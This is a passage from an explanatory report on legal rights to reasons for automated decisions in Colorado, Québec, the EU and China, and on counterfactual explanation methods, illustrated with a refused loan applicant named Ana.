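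Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, but the state repealed it before its main duties took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, requires companies to provide a plain-language description of such a decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

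Colorado's law applies even when a person is involved in the decision, as long as the software's output was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome. If the diligent officer refused Ana partly because of her 308 points, the lender would have to describe the score's role. A simple formula can also qualify, because the law covers technology that computes scores from personal data. The law excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

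The attorney general may bring back the requirement to give principal reasons through the rules that implement the law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require specific reasons for an unfavourable decision. If a score was one of those reasons, the company would also have to disclose it and the personal data behind it. A company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach. The draft is close to the CFPB's withdrawn guidance, but it would also apply to jobs, housing and public benefits.

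One of the draft's sample notices is almost a counterfactual. It tells a man seeking help with the costs of buying a home that he was automatically refused because his income is above the program's limit of $75,000. He learns both why he was refused and what income would have avoided the refusal. However, the draft does not generally require companies to state what would have changed the result, and it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough.

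The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to a presumption that software influenced a human decision. The presumption would apply if the decision-maker reviewed the software's output and her decision was consistent with it, and the company would then have to show that the output had not materially influenced her. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently. That is true, but the person affected can't see how the reviewer decided, and the company can produce its records. Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a similar presumption in the SCHUFA cases for the same reason.

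Crenshaw also opposes giving people their scores on request, because they could use the scores to work out how a model operates. The attorney general must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, so companies will have little time to adapt.

A lender in Colorado can use its ECOA notice for both purposes if it adds what the state requires. Ana's notice would have to describe the software's role and tell her how to find out which data the lender used and where they came from. It would also have to tell her how to correct the data and request human review, which the lender must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. She could have the missed payment corrected, but the law gives her no right to have the score itself corrected. Only the attorney general can enforce these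 duties.

### Québec's right to reasons and principal factors

Québec's Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector expressly grants a right to reasons. Section 12.1, in force since 22 September 2023, applies when a business bases a decision exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The person does not have to show that the decision affected her significantly, so the section could apply even to a decision about a €10 phone contract.

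The business must tell her that the decision was automated no later than when it informs her of the result. If she asks, it must also disclose:

- the personal information it used;
- the reasons for the decision, and the principal factors and parameters that led to it;
- her right to have that information corrected.

She must also have an opportunity to present her observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

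The sentence about €1,050 more income would satisfy little of this. A letter like the one EU law seems to call for, with all four inputs, her score and the threshold, would come closer, but it should also identify the inputs that lowered her score the most. The Act does not define "parameters". It could mean the threshold of 350, the weights or both, so a cautious lender would disclose the threshold and at least describe the relative weights.

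If the missed payment was not hers, Ana could have it corrected and ask the employee to reconsider her application, though the Act does not require the lender to approve it.

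## Explaining what online services recommend

A film service that puts a thriller at the top of Ana's screen has not refused her anything, and she will probably never ask for its reasons. Online services constantly make similar choices about posts, products, sellers and videos. Lawmakers in the EU and China have mostly responded by requiring each service to publish one general description of its recommender system, the software that selects and orders what people see.

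### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on online platforms and search engines. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform's terms and conditions to set out in plain language the "main parameters" of its recommender system and any options for changing them. According to Reviglio and Fabbri's *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, the description must cover at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples. It adds that a platform need not list every parameter and that Article 27 does not cover search engines.

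According to Article 27, the parameters must "explain why certain information is suggested" to the user. This explanation appears in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone, so Ana cannot use Article 27 to find out why she in particular got the thriller. The film service could comply by writing that it mainly recommends films similar to those a customer has watched and, to a lesser extent, films popular in her country, provided that it also says why.

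People who post content have a stronger right when a platform demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules. Article 17 then requires the platform to give the author specific reasons. The author has no such right if the post simply ranks low.

Users also get some control over what they see. Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several ways of ordering content must let people switch between them at any time, directly from where the recommendations appear. Article 38, as reproduced by Prighter, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling. On social media, this option is often a chronological feed.

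### Sellers on marketplaces

A pottery seller whose products fall from the first page of a marketplace to the fifth can lose more than Ana does when a service recommends a dull film. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), known as the Platform-to-Business Regulation, protects businesses that reach consumers through these services. Article 5 requires a marketplace to state the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must publish a similar description, although they have no contract with the websites they rank. If sellers can pay for a better position, the service must explain how they can do so and how payment affects ranking.

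The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these rules overlap with Article 27 of the DSA, which mainly protects consumers but covers business users too. The older regulation is more explicit about the purpose of the description, which is to let sellers understand whether, how and to what extent the ranking takes account of the characteristics of their goods. According to the preamble, this should help them present those goods better. A marketplace does not have to disclose its algorithms, but it may not cite its commercial interests to withhold the main parameters.

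The potter still can't demand to know why she fell to the fifth page if her competitors did better, but she can if the marketplace restricted her listing, which the preamble says includes demoting it. Under Article 4, the marketplace must then give her a statement of reasons that cites the specific facts and the rule it applied, and she must have it by the time the restriction takes effect. She can dispute those facts through the marketplace's internal complaints system, which all but small providers must have. In practice she may struggle to tell a demotion from an ordinary fall in the ranking, and the marketplace has little incentive to classify a change as a demotion.

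The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus package, so a seller who wants to rely on it should first check that the relevant article still applies.

### China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation

China has regulated recommender systems since 1 March 2022 through provisions that Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The provisions define recommendation broadly enough to cover search filters, rankings and the dispatching of workers. Article 16 requires providers to tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms.

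Article 17 gives users more control than the DSA does. Providers of any size must let users either turn off personalisation or turn off algorithmic recommendations altogether. They must also let users choose or delete the tags that a service has attached to them, such as "new parent" or "interested in loans".

The same article requires a provider to "give an explanation" when its algorithms have a major influence on users' rights and interests. It does not specify what the explanation must contain or whether a user can demand one. However, the provisions are based partly on China's Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 24 of that law lets individuals demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major influence on them. Chinese users therefore have an individual right to an explanation, but only for decisions that meet a threshold much like the GDPR's. The penalties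 under the provisions are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

European courts and regulators have paid more attention to whether users can turn off profiling than to the quality of explanations. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which Fabbri (2026) analyses in *Ineffective by design*. Users of Facebook and Instagram could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps returned them to the profiled one when they moved to another section or reopened the app. The court held that this breached Articles 27(3) and 38, and ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice and make the option easy to find.

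In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld these orders in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, though it plans to contest it in full proceedings, so the judgment adds little on what Article 27 means. The court did accept a small downward arrow beside "For You" as a clear enough sign that other feeds exist. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri notes that the European Commission has issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3).

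In May, the Irish media regulator opened two investigations into Meta over the same problem (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The regulator can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover. Meta asked a court in July to halt the investigations, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). EDRi (2026) has filed a similar complaint against YouTube.

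The Commission has dealt with the explanations themselves in cases against online shops. In June 2025 it made a set of promises by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding (European Commission, *Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). One promise was to explain in plain language how AliExpress recommends products, including on the search results page. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, calls this a good start but wants AliExpress to disclose all its categories of input data and their weights. His objection is fair, since a promise of "easily accessible information" gives a regulator little to measure. The €550 million fine that AliExpress received in July 2026 concerned the sale of illegal products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching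 the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

In February 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein, partly over the transparency of its recommender systems (*Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act*). The case could lead to the first official view on how detailed a description of the main parameters must be.

### Counterfactuals that remove past actions

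A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal changes facts about the applicant, such as her income. Many recommender systems learn mainly from what people click, buy or watch, so a counterfactual for a recommendation usually removes past actions: "Had you not watched these two films, we would have shown you a documentary." The smallest such change is the shortest list of actions whose removal would have put a different item at the top of the recommendations.

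In 2020, Ghazimatin and colleagues published PRINCE, an early method for finding such lists. It works with recommenders that link users, products and categories in a network. The recommender simulates a walk that starts at the user, follows links at random and keeps returning to the start. Products get high scores if the walk reaches them often. Each past action is one of the user's links, so PRINCE can calculate what that action contributed to each product's score.

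Suppose Ana has watched five titles, and her film service adds up points for three films it could recommend. It gives one of them, a thriller, 5 extra points because it produced that film.

| Source of points | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary | Thriller's lead over comedy | Thriller's lead over documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy film | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Crime series | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
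| Courtroom drama | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature film | 1 | 4 | 7 | −3 | −6 |
| Cookery show | 1 | 4 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| Bonus for own production | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 18 | 4 | 8 |

PRINCE would take each rival film in turn. For the comedy, it removes the title that contributed most to the thriller's lead, then the next, until the comedy is ahead. Removing the spy film reduces the lead from 4 to 2, and removing the crime series reduces it to 0, a tie. PRINCE therefore also removes the courtroom drama, so this list has three titles.

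Removing the spy film cuts the thriller's lead over the documentary from 8 points to 2, and removing the crime series as well puts the documentary 3 points ahead. With both titles gone, the documentary has 14 points, and the thriller and the comedy have 11 each. PRINCE picks this list because it needs only two titles, even though the comedy was the original runner-up.

In general, let dᵢ be the number of points by which action i favoured the recommended film over a given rival, and let G be the recommended film's total lead. The task is to find the smallest set of actions R for which

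Σ dᵢ (over the actions in R) > G

Because the contributions add up, removing the largest first always gives the shortest list for that rival. This avoids checking every combination of films, and there are 1,313,400 ways to remove three films from a history of 200. Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on data from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, where it gave shorter explanations than simpler search methods.

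The shortcut fails for recommenders based on neural networks, in which the effect of one film can depend on the others. ACCENT, which Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy proposed in 2021, instead estimates how the gap between two products' scores would change if the recommender had been trained without a particular action. The estimate can be wrong, so the researchers retrained the recommender without the actions listed in the explanation to check whether the recommendation changed.

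"Had you not watched" can therefore mean two things. A service can delete the spy film from Ana's history and run the existing model again, or it can retrain the model as if she had never watched the film. The first method shows her what she would see if she removed the film from her history today, which is probably what she wants to know. If the service lets her edit her history, she can test the explanation herself, whereas a refused borrower cannot easily raise their income to test theirs.

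### Whether such a statement discloses the main parameters

Ana learns from the sentence about the two films that her viewing history matters, but not how much it matters compared with popularity, location or anything else. The sentence therefore can't replace the general description that Article 27 requires.

It also leaves out the 5-point bonus that the service gave its own film. Without it, the thriller would have had 21 points and the comedy 22, so the bonus decided the recommendation. An explanation found by removing only Ana's actions can never mention the bonus. A service that didn't want to disclose it could truthfully send her the sentence about the two films. A marketplace that favours its own products is less able to conceal this, because Article 7 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires it to describe such treatment in its terms and conditions.

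Counterfactuals could still help a service write its general description. The service could switch off one parameter at a time for a large sample of users and count how often the top recommendation changes. If ignoring viewing history changed it for 70% of users and ignoring location changed it for 4%, the service would have evidence that history matters far more. The preamble to the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires descriptions to rest on actual data about the relevance of the parameters, and this test would be an easy way to get such data. The percentages can mislead, however, because two parameters that carry much the same information can both look unimportant if only one is switched off at a time.

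### Job advertisements and other serious effects

One film recommendation is too trivial to count as a significant effect under the GDPR, so Ana has no individual right to an explanation of it. A recommendation that affects her work or health might be different. In their guidelines, EDPB (2025), the EU's data protection regulators say it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content is a decision under Article 22, particularly if it can have serious consequences for that person.

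Harm can also build up over many recommendations. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA because its feed shows people more and more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding concerns TikTok's duty to assess and reduce risks, and doesn't give users a right to reasons. But a user could argue that the feed as a whole affects her significantly, much as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the combined effect of many small decisions on Uber drivers.

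Job advertisements are probably the strongest case. Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to show users the main parameters used in targeting, as Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* explains, so a person who sees a job advertisement has a right to some information about it. Someone the platform doesn't show the advertisement to can't get that information and may never learn that the job existed. She would have to rely on the GDPR and show a significant effect. Missing one advertisement that she could easily have found elsewhere would hardly be enough, but months of seeing only badly paid vacancies on the main job site in her field might be.

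Article 86 of the AI Act may help her from December 2027, since Annex III expressly lists systems for placing targeted job advertisements.

A counterfactual could be useful to a woman looking for work: "Had you not clicked on three part-time vacancies, we would have shown you this full-time one." She could then correct the impression that she only wants part-time work. But if the system withheld the advertisement because she is a woman, a counterfactual about her clicks might not reveal that. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's algorithm had discriminated by sex in distributing job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users.

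To detect this, someone would have to change her recorded sex, keep her history the same and see whether the advertisement appears. Even that test fails if the system has no record of her sex and infers it from her behaviour. A list of past actions might then be more revealing, provided the platform did not choose a more innocent list. If she would have seen the advertisement had she not visited a maternity clinic's page, she would have good reason to complain.

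## Computing a counterfactual explanation

Ana's lender can find a counterfactual with simple arithmetic, because each €100 of income always adds 4 points. In a neural network, the effect of each input isn't fixed in this way, so a lender that uses one has to search for inputs that would lead to an acceptance.

The best-known method of searching for a counterfactual comes from a 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. A counterfactual describes how the result depends on facts about the person, so a lender can give one without revealing how the model works internally.

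This method hides the model's inner workings only from the customer. It is efficient because the computer can use those workings to calculate whether to raise or lower each input. A lender that rents a model and sees only its scores would need another method or the vendor's help.

### The 2017 formula

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its scores fit past records. To find a counterfactual, the method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's inputs instead. It looks for the altered inputs x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

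λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x stands for Ana's actual inputs, x′ for the altered ones, f(x′) for the score the model gives the altered inputs, and y′ for the score she needed, 350. The first term is the squared gap between the new score and the target. The second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the altered inputs and her real ones. The number λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts compared with moving away from her real inputs. The computer finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

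Suppose only Ana's income may change, and €800 counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 0.001, the best answer is an income of €2,859, which gives her 334 points. With λ at 0.01, it is €3,211 and 348.4 points, and with λ at 1, it is €3,249.61 and 349.98 points. The search never reaches the target exactly, because close to it the squared gap becomes tiny while every extra euro still adds to the distance. If the lender put €3,249.61 in its letter, it would be giving Ana an income at which it would have refused her, so it has to round up to €3,250 and run the model again.

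### Measuring distance

Income, years and missed payments come in different units, so the formula needs a common scale. For example, Wachter and colleagues used a network to predict law students' grades. It predicted slightly below-average results for a student with an entrance exam score of 30.5 and an earlier grade average of 3.3, and they calculated what would have produced an average prediction. When they added up squared changes without scaling, the counterfactual was an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4, which is above the top of the usual American scale. Grades vary much less than exam scores, but the formula counted a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point. When they divided each change by the input's standard deviation, the counterfactual was an exam score of 33.0 with the same grade average.

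The version they settled on adds up the changes without squaring them:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / sⱼ

The symbol sⱼ is the typical spread of input j, measured by the median absolute deviation. This is the median of the distances between each person's value and the median value in the data.

Leaving out the squares tends to produce answers that change few inputs. For Ana, we can take the typical spreads to be €800 for income, 3 years for time at an address, 1 missed payment, and 20 percentage points for credit use. With squared changes, the nearest approved version of Ana has €422 more income, nine more months at her address, 0.5 fewer missed payments, and credit use of 53%. Half a missed payment is impossible, and a letter listing four small changes would be hard to follow. Without the squares, the nearest approved version differs only in income.

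The table shows five changes that would bring Ana to exactly 350 points, with their distances under two assumptions about how much incomes vary.

| Change | Distance if the income spread is €800 | Distance if it is €400 |
|---|---|---|
| €1,050 more income | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| No missed payment and €300 more income | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| No missed payment and credit use of 48% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Credit use of 18% | 2.10 | 2.10 |
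| 8.4 more years at her address | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The extra income is the smallest change only if the spread is above €750, as it is at €800. Between €500 and €750, the smallest change is having no missed payment and €300 more income. At €400, the smallest change combines the missed payment with credit use, and the extra income is the second largest.

So the lender's choice of scale decides whether the "smallest change" includes the missed payment. Honest lenders could choose different scales, because incomes vary more among all applicants than among existing customers, and a statistician could defend either group as the reference. The lender can't use the 2017 method for missed payments if more than half of its applicants have none, because the method divides by the median absolute deviation, which is then zero. The lender has to pick another number. If it picked 0.5 instead of 1, the nearest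 change in the right-hand column would be credit use of 18%, which leaves out the missed payment.

Counting how many inputs change, and ignoring by how much, avoids the problem of scale but leaves ties. Three of Ana's five counterfactuals tie because each changes a single input. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, counted such ties in tree ensembles, models that add up the results of many small decision trees. They treated input values as the same if swapping one for another never affects the model's output. In the cases where the count finished within five minutes, a typical prediction had 19 equally small changes that would have reversed it, and one had 17,697.

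### Limits on which inputs may change

Ana can raise her income and pay down her credit, but she can't undo a missed payment or live somewhere for eight years by next spring. Later methods let the lender add such limits to the search. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) describe the usual kinds in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*: the lender can fix an input at its present value, let it move in only one direction, or restrict it to certain values. The lender can also weight each input so that the search prefers changes that people find easier.

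If the search cannot change Ana's missed payment and can add at most a year to her time at the address, it returns €1,050 more income with the wider income spread and credit use of 18% with the narrower one. She could work towards either change.

Limits of this kind suit explanations meant for recourse better than those meant for contesting a decision. For two black students in the law school data, the 2017 method returned both a higher exam score and a different race. One of them was told, in effect, that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. The students cannot change their race, but the explanations reveal that the model used it against them. A search that held race fixed would have returned some other change and hidden this. Similarly, if the search holds Ana's missed payment fixed, the explanation will not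 mention the one item she might want to dispute. A lender therefore has to decide what the explanation is for before limiting the search.

The nearest counterfactual may also describe a person who could not exist. Searching for a counterfactual closely resembles searching for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives a completely different answer. Wachter and colleagues noted the resemblance and warned that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a close one. Khouna and colleagues enforce this with an outlier detector, fitted to real records, that rejects unusual combinations of inputs. In two credit datasets, using the detector raised the share of nearest counterfactuals that were plausible by that test from 68% and 70% to 100%, but each took about four times as long to find.

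However, the detector learns from the people in the records. If few young people with high incomes have applied, it may reject a counterfactual that describes one, even if that counterfactual is realistic for the person asking.

### Several counterfactuals at once

Wachter and colleagues thought that several counterfactuals would often be more useful than the single nearest one. Their search can get stuck at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they ran it from many random starting points and suggested offering the different answers as a set. Later tools, such as DiCE in 2020, were designed to find counterfactuals that differ from one another.

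The search has to require answers that differ, because the nearest few are often alike. With the wider income spread, the two nearest changes for Ana both involve more income. A simple remedy is to forbid any input that an earlier answer has used. After the €1,050 income change, the search then returns no missed payment combined with credit use of 48%, followed by 8.4 more years at her address. Together, the three answers cover all four inputs.

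Ignatiev and colleagues propose a different way to build a set. Their method accepts a group of inputs only if no smaller group within it could reverse the result, and it can list such groups one after another. This keeps each statement short. Ana's income, credit use and years at her address could each reverse the refusal alone, but the missed payment could not. Any group that combines the missed payment with one of those three inputs is larger than necessary, so the method would leave it out. The complete list would therefore contain three statements, and a lender could give Ana all of them without telling her about the missed payment, which might belong to another customer.

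### Causal models of what an action changes

All the methods so far change some inputs and leave the rest as they are, so they miss side effects. For example, if Ana moved for a better-paid job, she would lose the 10 points she gets for her years at her address.

A causal model adds equations for such side effects. If taking the job means moving, Ana's score in the new city is 300 + 4m − 30 − 60, where m is her monthly income in hundreds of euros. To reach 350, she needs an m of 35, or €3,500 a month. Side effects can also help. If Ana stays where she is and uses part of each raise to pay off her credit card, every extra €100 of income might lower her credit use by 2 percentage points. Each €100 would then add 6 points to her score, and €700 more a month would be enough.

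The weakness is the figure of 2 percentage points, because the lender knows its own formula exactly but can only estimate what Ana would do with a raise. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that causal models are often unknown in practice and have to come from data or experts. A lender that gave Ana the figure of €700 would be predicting how she would use the money, and it would refuse her again if she spent it on rent instead.

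Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they doubted that organisations could build accurate ones and explain them to lay people. They also had in mind someone checking her file for errors, and treating the inputs as independent is sensible for that purpose. If the lender misread Ana's payslip, correcting the mistake changes only her recorded income.

The lender may be able to protect Ana from some side effects without predicting them. Ignatiev and colleagues compute counterfactuals that hold for a whole range of cases. Each one states which inputs have to change, which have to stay the same and which may take any value. Ana's could say, "With €3,500 a month, and the same payment record and credit use, we would have approved you however recently you had moved." This asks for more income than the nearest counterfactual does, but it is true whether or not she changes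 city, so the lender doesn't have to predict whether she will. In the researchers' tests, an average of 58% of inputs could take any value for tree ensembles. For neural networks only about 20% could, so the guarantees were much narrower.

### How hard an exact search is

Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy for a linear formula, like the one Ana's lender uses, or a single decision tree. It is hard for a model that combines many trees, because a change that helps Ana in one tree may count against her in another, so the search has to consider the trees together. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of values.

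Artelt and colleagues collected the known results. The problem is NP-hard for neural networks, tree ensembles and models that compare a person with her nearest neighbours in the data. No method can always solve an NP-hard problem in a time that grows reasonably with the problem's size, unless the widely held belief that P does not equal NP is false. The three researchers then proved that, for these kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs, no fast method can guarantee even an approximate answer within any useful factor of the best value of a formula like the 2017 one. The question is largely open for inputs such as income, which can take any value.

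These are statements about the worst case, and ordinary credit models can be much easier. Khouna and colleagues use the fact that a tree only compares inputs with fixed thresholds. If no tree has a threshold between €2,900 and €3,000, the model can't distinguish incomes in that range, so the search can treat the range as one value. Their program picks one range for each input and proves that no closer combination would change the decision. On two credit datasets, with ensembles of 100 trees, the median search took about 3 seconds, including setting up the problem. A lender with a model of that size would find it hard to argue that exact search takes too much computation.

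Many tools use shortcuts instead. The same researchers report that these can overshoot the smallest change more than tenfold. With an error that large, the lender's letter would tell Ana that she would have been approved if she had earned €10,500 more a month. That would be true, but she would probably give up. The size of the error can also vary, so the same software may give one applicant a nearly minimal target and another a far more demanding one. An exact search avoids these errors, but it finds the smallest change only according to the distance measure the lender has chosen.

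Ignatiev and colleagues compared their method with several shortcuts on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. A public implementation of the 2017 method returned a counterfactual that the model confirmed in 92% of cases for tree ensembles and 89% for neural networks. The confirmed counterfactuals typically changed 15 or 16 inputs, in datasets that had 27 on average. DiCE almost always succeeded and typically changed two inputs, while the new method always succeeded and typically changed one. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because the 2017 formula minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. Even so, a refused borrower can do little with a list of 16 changes. The neural networks tested were tiny, with at most 1,121 adjustable weights, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

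Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers should often look for a reasonably good counterfactual rather than the best one. They add that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that need the exact answer.

### When the input is a prompt

Suppose Ana's lender asks a large language model to write an assessment based on her bank statements and covering letter. The input is now a prompt (the text the model receives), with no income field to raise by €1,050. The output is a page of prose that may differ each time the lender runs the same prompt.

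In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapt counterfactuals to generative AI. They run a prompt many times, use a classifier to give each output a label or score, such as "negative" or "toxic", and combine the results, for example by averaging them. A prompt counterfactual is a minimal set of words or sentences whose removal from the prompt moves the combined result past a chosen threshold.

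The paper's simplest example prompts GPT-2, an old language model, for a "horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, the stories were negative on average, but some were cheerful. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, though a fair number of stories were still gloomy. The explanation therefore describes what usually happens. It also depends on the threshold, since a user who wanted almost no gloomy stories would need a different explanation and might not get one.

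To find such words, the algorithm hides one part of the prompt at a time behind underscores, reruns the prompt and records the new score. If hiding single parts is not enough, it tries combinations, starting with the smallest. The number of runs grows quickly. A prompt of 40 sentences has 780 pairs, and testing each pair 100 times takes 78,000 outputs.

Running the language model fewer times saves money but makes the results less reliable. In one test, language models wrote articles from news headlines, and a classifier judged their political leaning. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, LLaMA produced right-leaning text in 8 of 10 runs. Hiding "RFK" reduced this to 3, but so did hiding "accusation" and "after" together. Some of these effects may be due to chance. If LLaMA produced right-leaning text 60% of the time, and hiding a word made no difference,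 fewer than 5 of 10 runs would still be right-leaning about one time in six.

Together, the words do seem to affect the text's political slant. The model OLMo wrote right-leaning text for 49.8% of 100 new headlines that contained many of the identified words. After the researchers replaced those words with synonyms, the share fell to 31.4%.

For Ana, a prompt counterfactual might read: "Our system recommended refusal in 8 of 10 runs. Without the sentence about your gap between jobs, it did so in 2." She would learn which sentence counted against her and that the same file sometimes led to a recommendation to approve. But she would only learn how the model would have treated a file that didn't mention the gap, and it might treat someone who had worked without interruption differently. To find out, the lender would have to rewrite the sentence to say she had no gap and run the prompt again.

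A language model can also write the altered text itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model labels a text, edits it as little as possible to try to change that label, and then labels the edited version as a check. A lender that used this procedure on Ana's file should label both the original and the edited version many times, because a single changed label could be due to chance.

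## Choosing counterfactuals that let a person contest the decision

Ana's lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with €1,050 more monthly income, with credit use of 18%, or with no missed payment and €300 more income. Countless combinations of these changes would also have been enough. Huang and Grote call this the "Rashomon problem", after the film whose witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Someone has to choose which explanation goes into the letter, and the one that best helps Ana apply again may not help her if she wants this refusal reviewed.

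### What the smallest change takes for granted

Software usually chooses a counterfactual by looking for the smallest change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that this method relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to a definite action a person can take. Suppose Ana owes €1,800 on a credit card with a €3,000 limit, so she uses 60% of it. She could get down to 18% by repaying €1,260 or by persuading the bank to raise her limit to €10,000. The counterfactual covers both, although repaying the debt makes her a safer borrower and a higher limit probably doesn't.

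Barocas and colleagues also question whether data alone can make different inputs comparable. Dividing each change by the input's typical spread can make a change of €800 in monthly income equal to one missed payment, but it doesn't measure how hard either change would be for Ana. Changing her inputs can also affect more than this loan. For example, she could empty her savings to pay off her card and then have no deposit for a flat.

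Finally, counterfactuals tend to assume that the model stays the same, that increasing a favorable factor never lowers the score, and that the only outcomes are yes and no. Many lenders use scores to set interest rates too, so an income of €3,250 might get Ana a loan at a rate she would not accept.

The lender could choose better counterfactuals for Ana if it knew more about her savings, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the lender would have to pry into her life to respect her freedom to run it. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess what suits her. Either way the lender decides what to highlight, and they consider this power largely unchecked.

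### Selective disclosure

The lender's interests may favour some statements over others. Ana can hardly dispute her own salary, so the statement about income is unlikely to cause the lender trouble. If the lender also sells debt consolidation loans, the statement about credit use helps to advertise them. The statement about the missed payment invites Ana to dispute the lender's records. All of these statements are true, so an auditor who checked only for accuracy would accept any of them.

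According to Huang and Grote, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this kind of selection "explanation hacking". They propose giving people the explanation that best helps them understand why the organisation decided as it did. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to contest the decision. For example, an employer may have rejected an applicant mainly because he lacked experience, but would also have accepted him if he had been of another race. An honest explanation of the main reason would leave out the effect of his race, which is what he most needs to know to contest the rejection.

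Bordt and colleagues (2022) concluded more generally that explanations computed after a decision fail to achieve their purpose when the explainer and the recipient are adversaries. Freiesleben, Meding and König cite that work in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* and leave open who should provide the evidence in such cases and who should mediate.

A lender acting in good faith may limit its counterfactuals to things applicants can change, but this also keeps missed payments and race out of its letters. Regulating how lenders select counterfactuals therefore makes more sense than looking for a motive.

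### Information that should trigger a review

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke its decision, where "revoke" also covers reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. The information need not be an explanation. For example, it might help Ana's case if the lender told her that its model was very unsure about her. The definition fits EU law well because the CJEU also linked explanations to contesting decisions.

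Counterfactuals are most promising as evidence of discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and did badly on personality tests that an algorithm took into account. To argue discrimination, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had affected his answers and had little to do with the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this. For a candidate without such reports, the same counterfactual might be useless.

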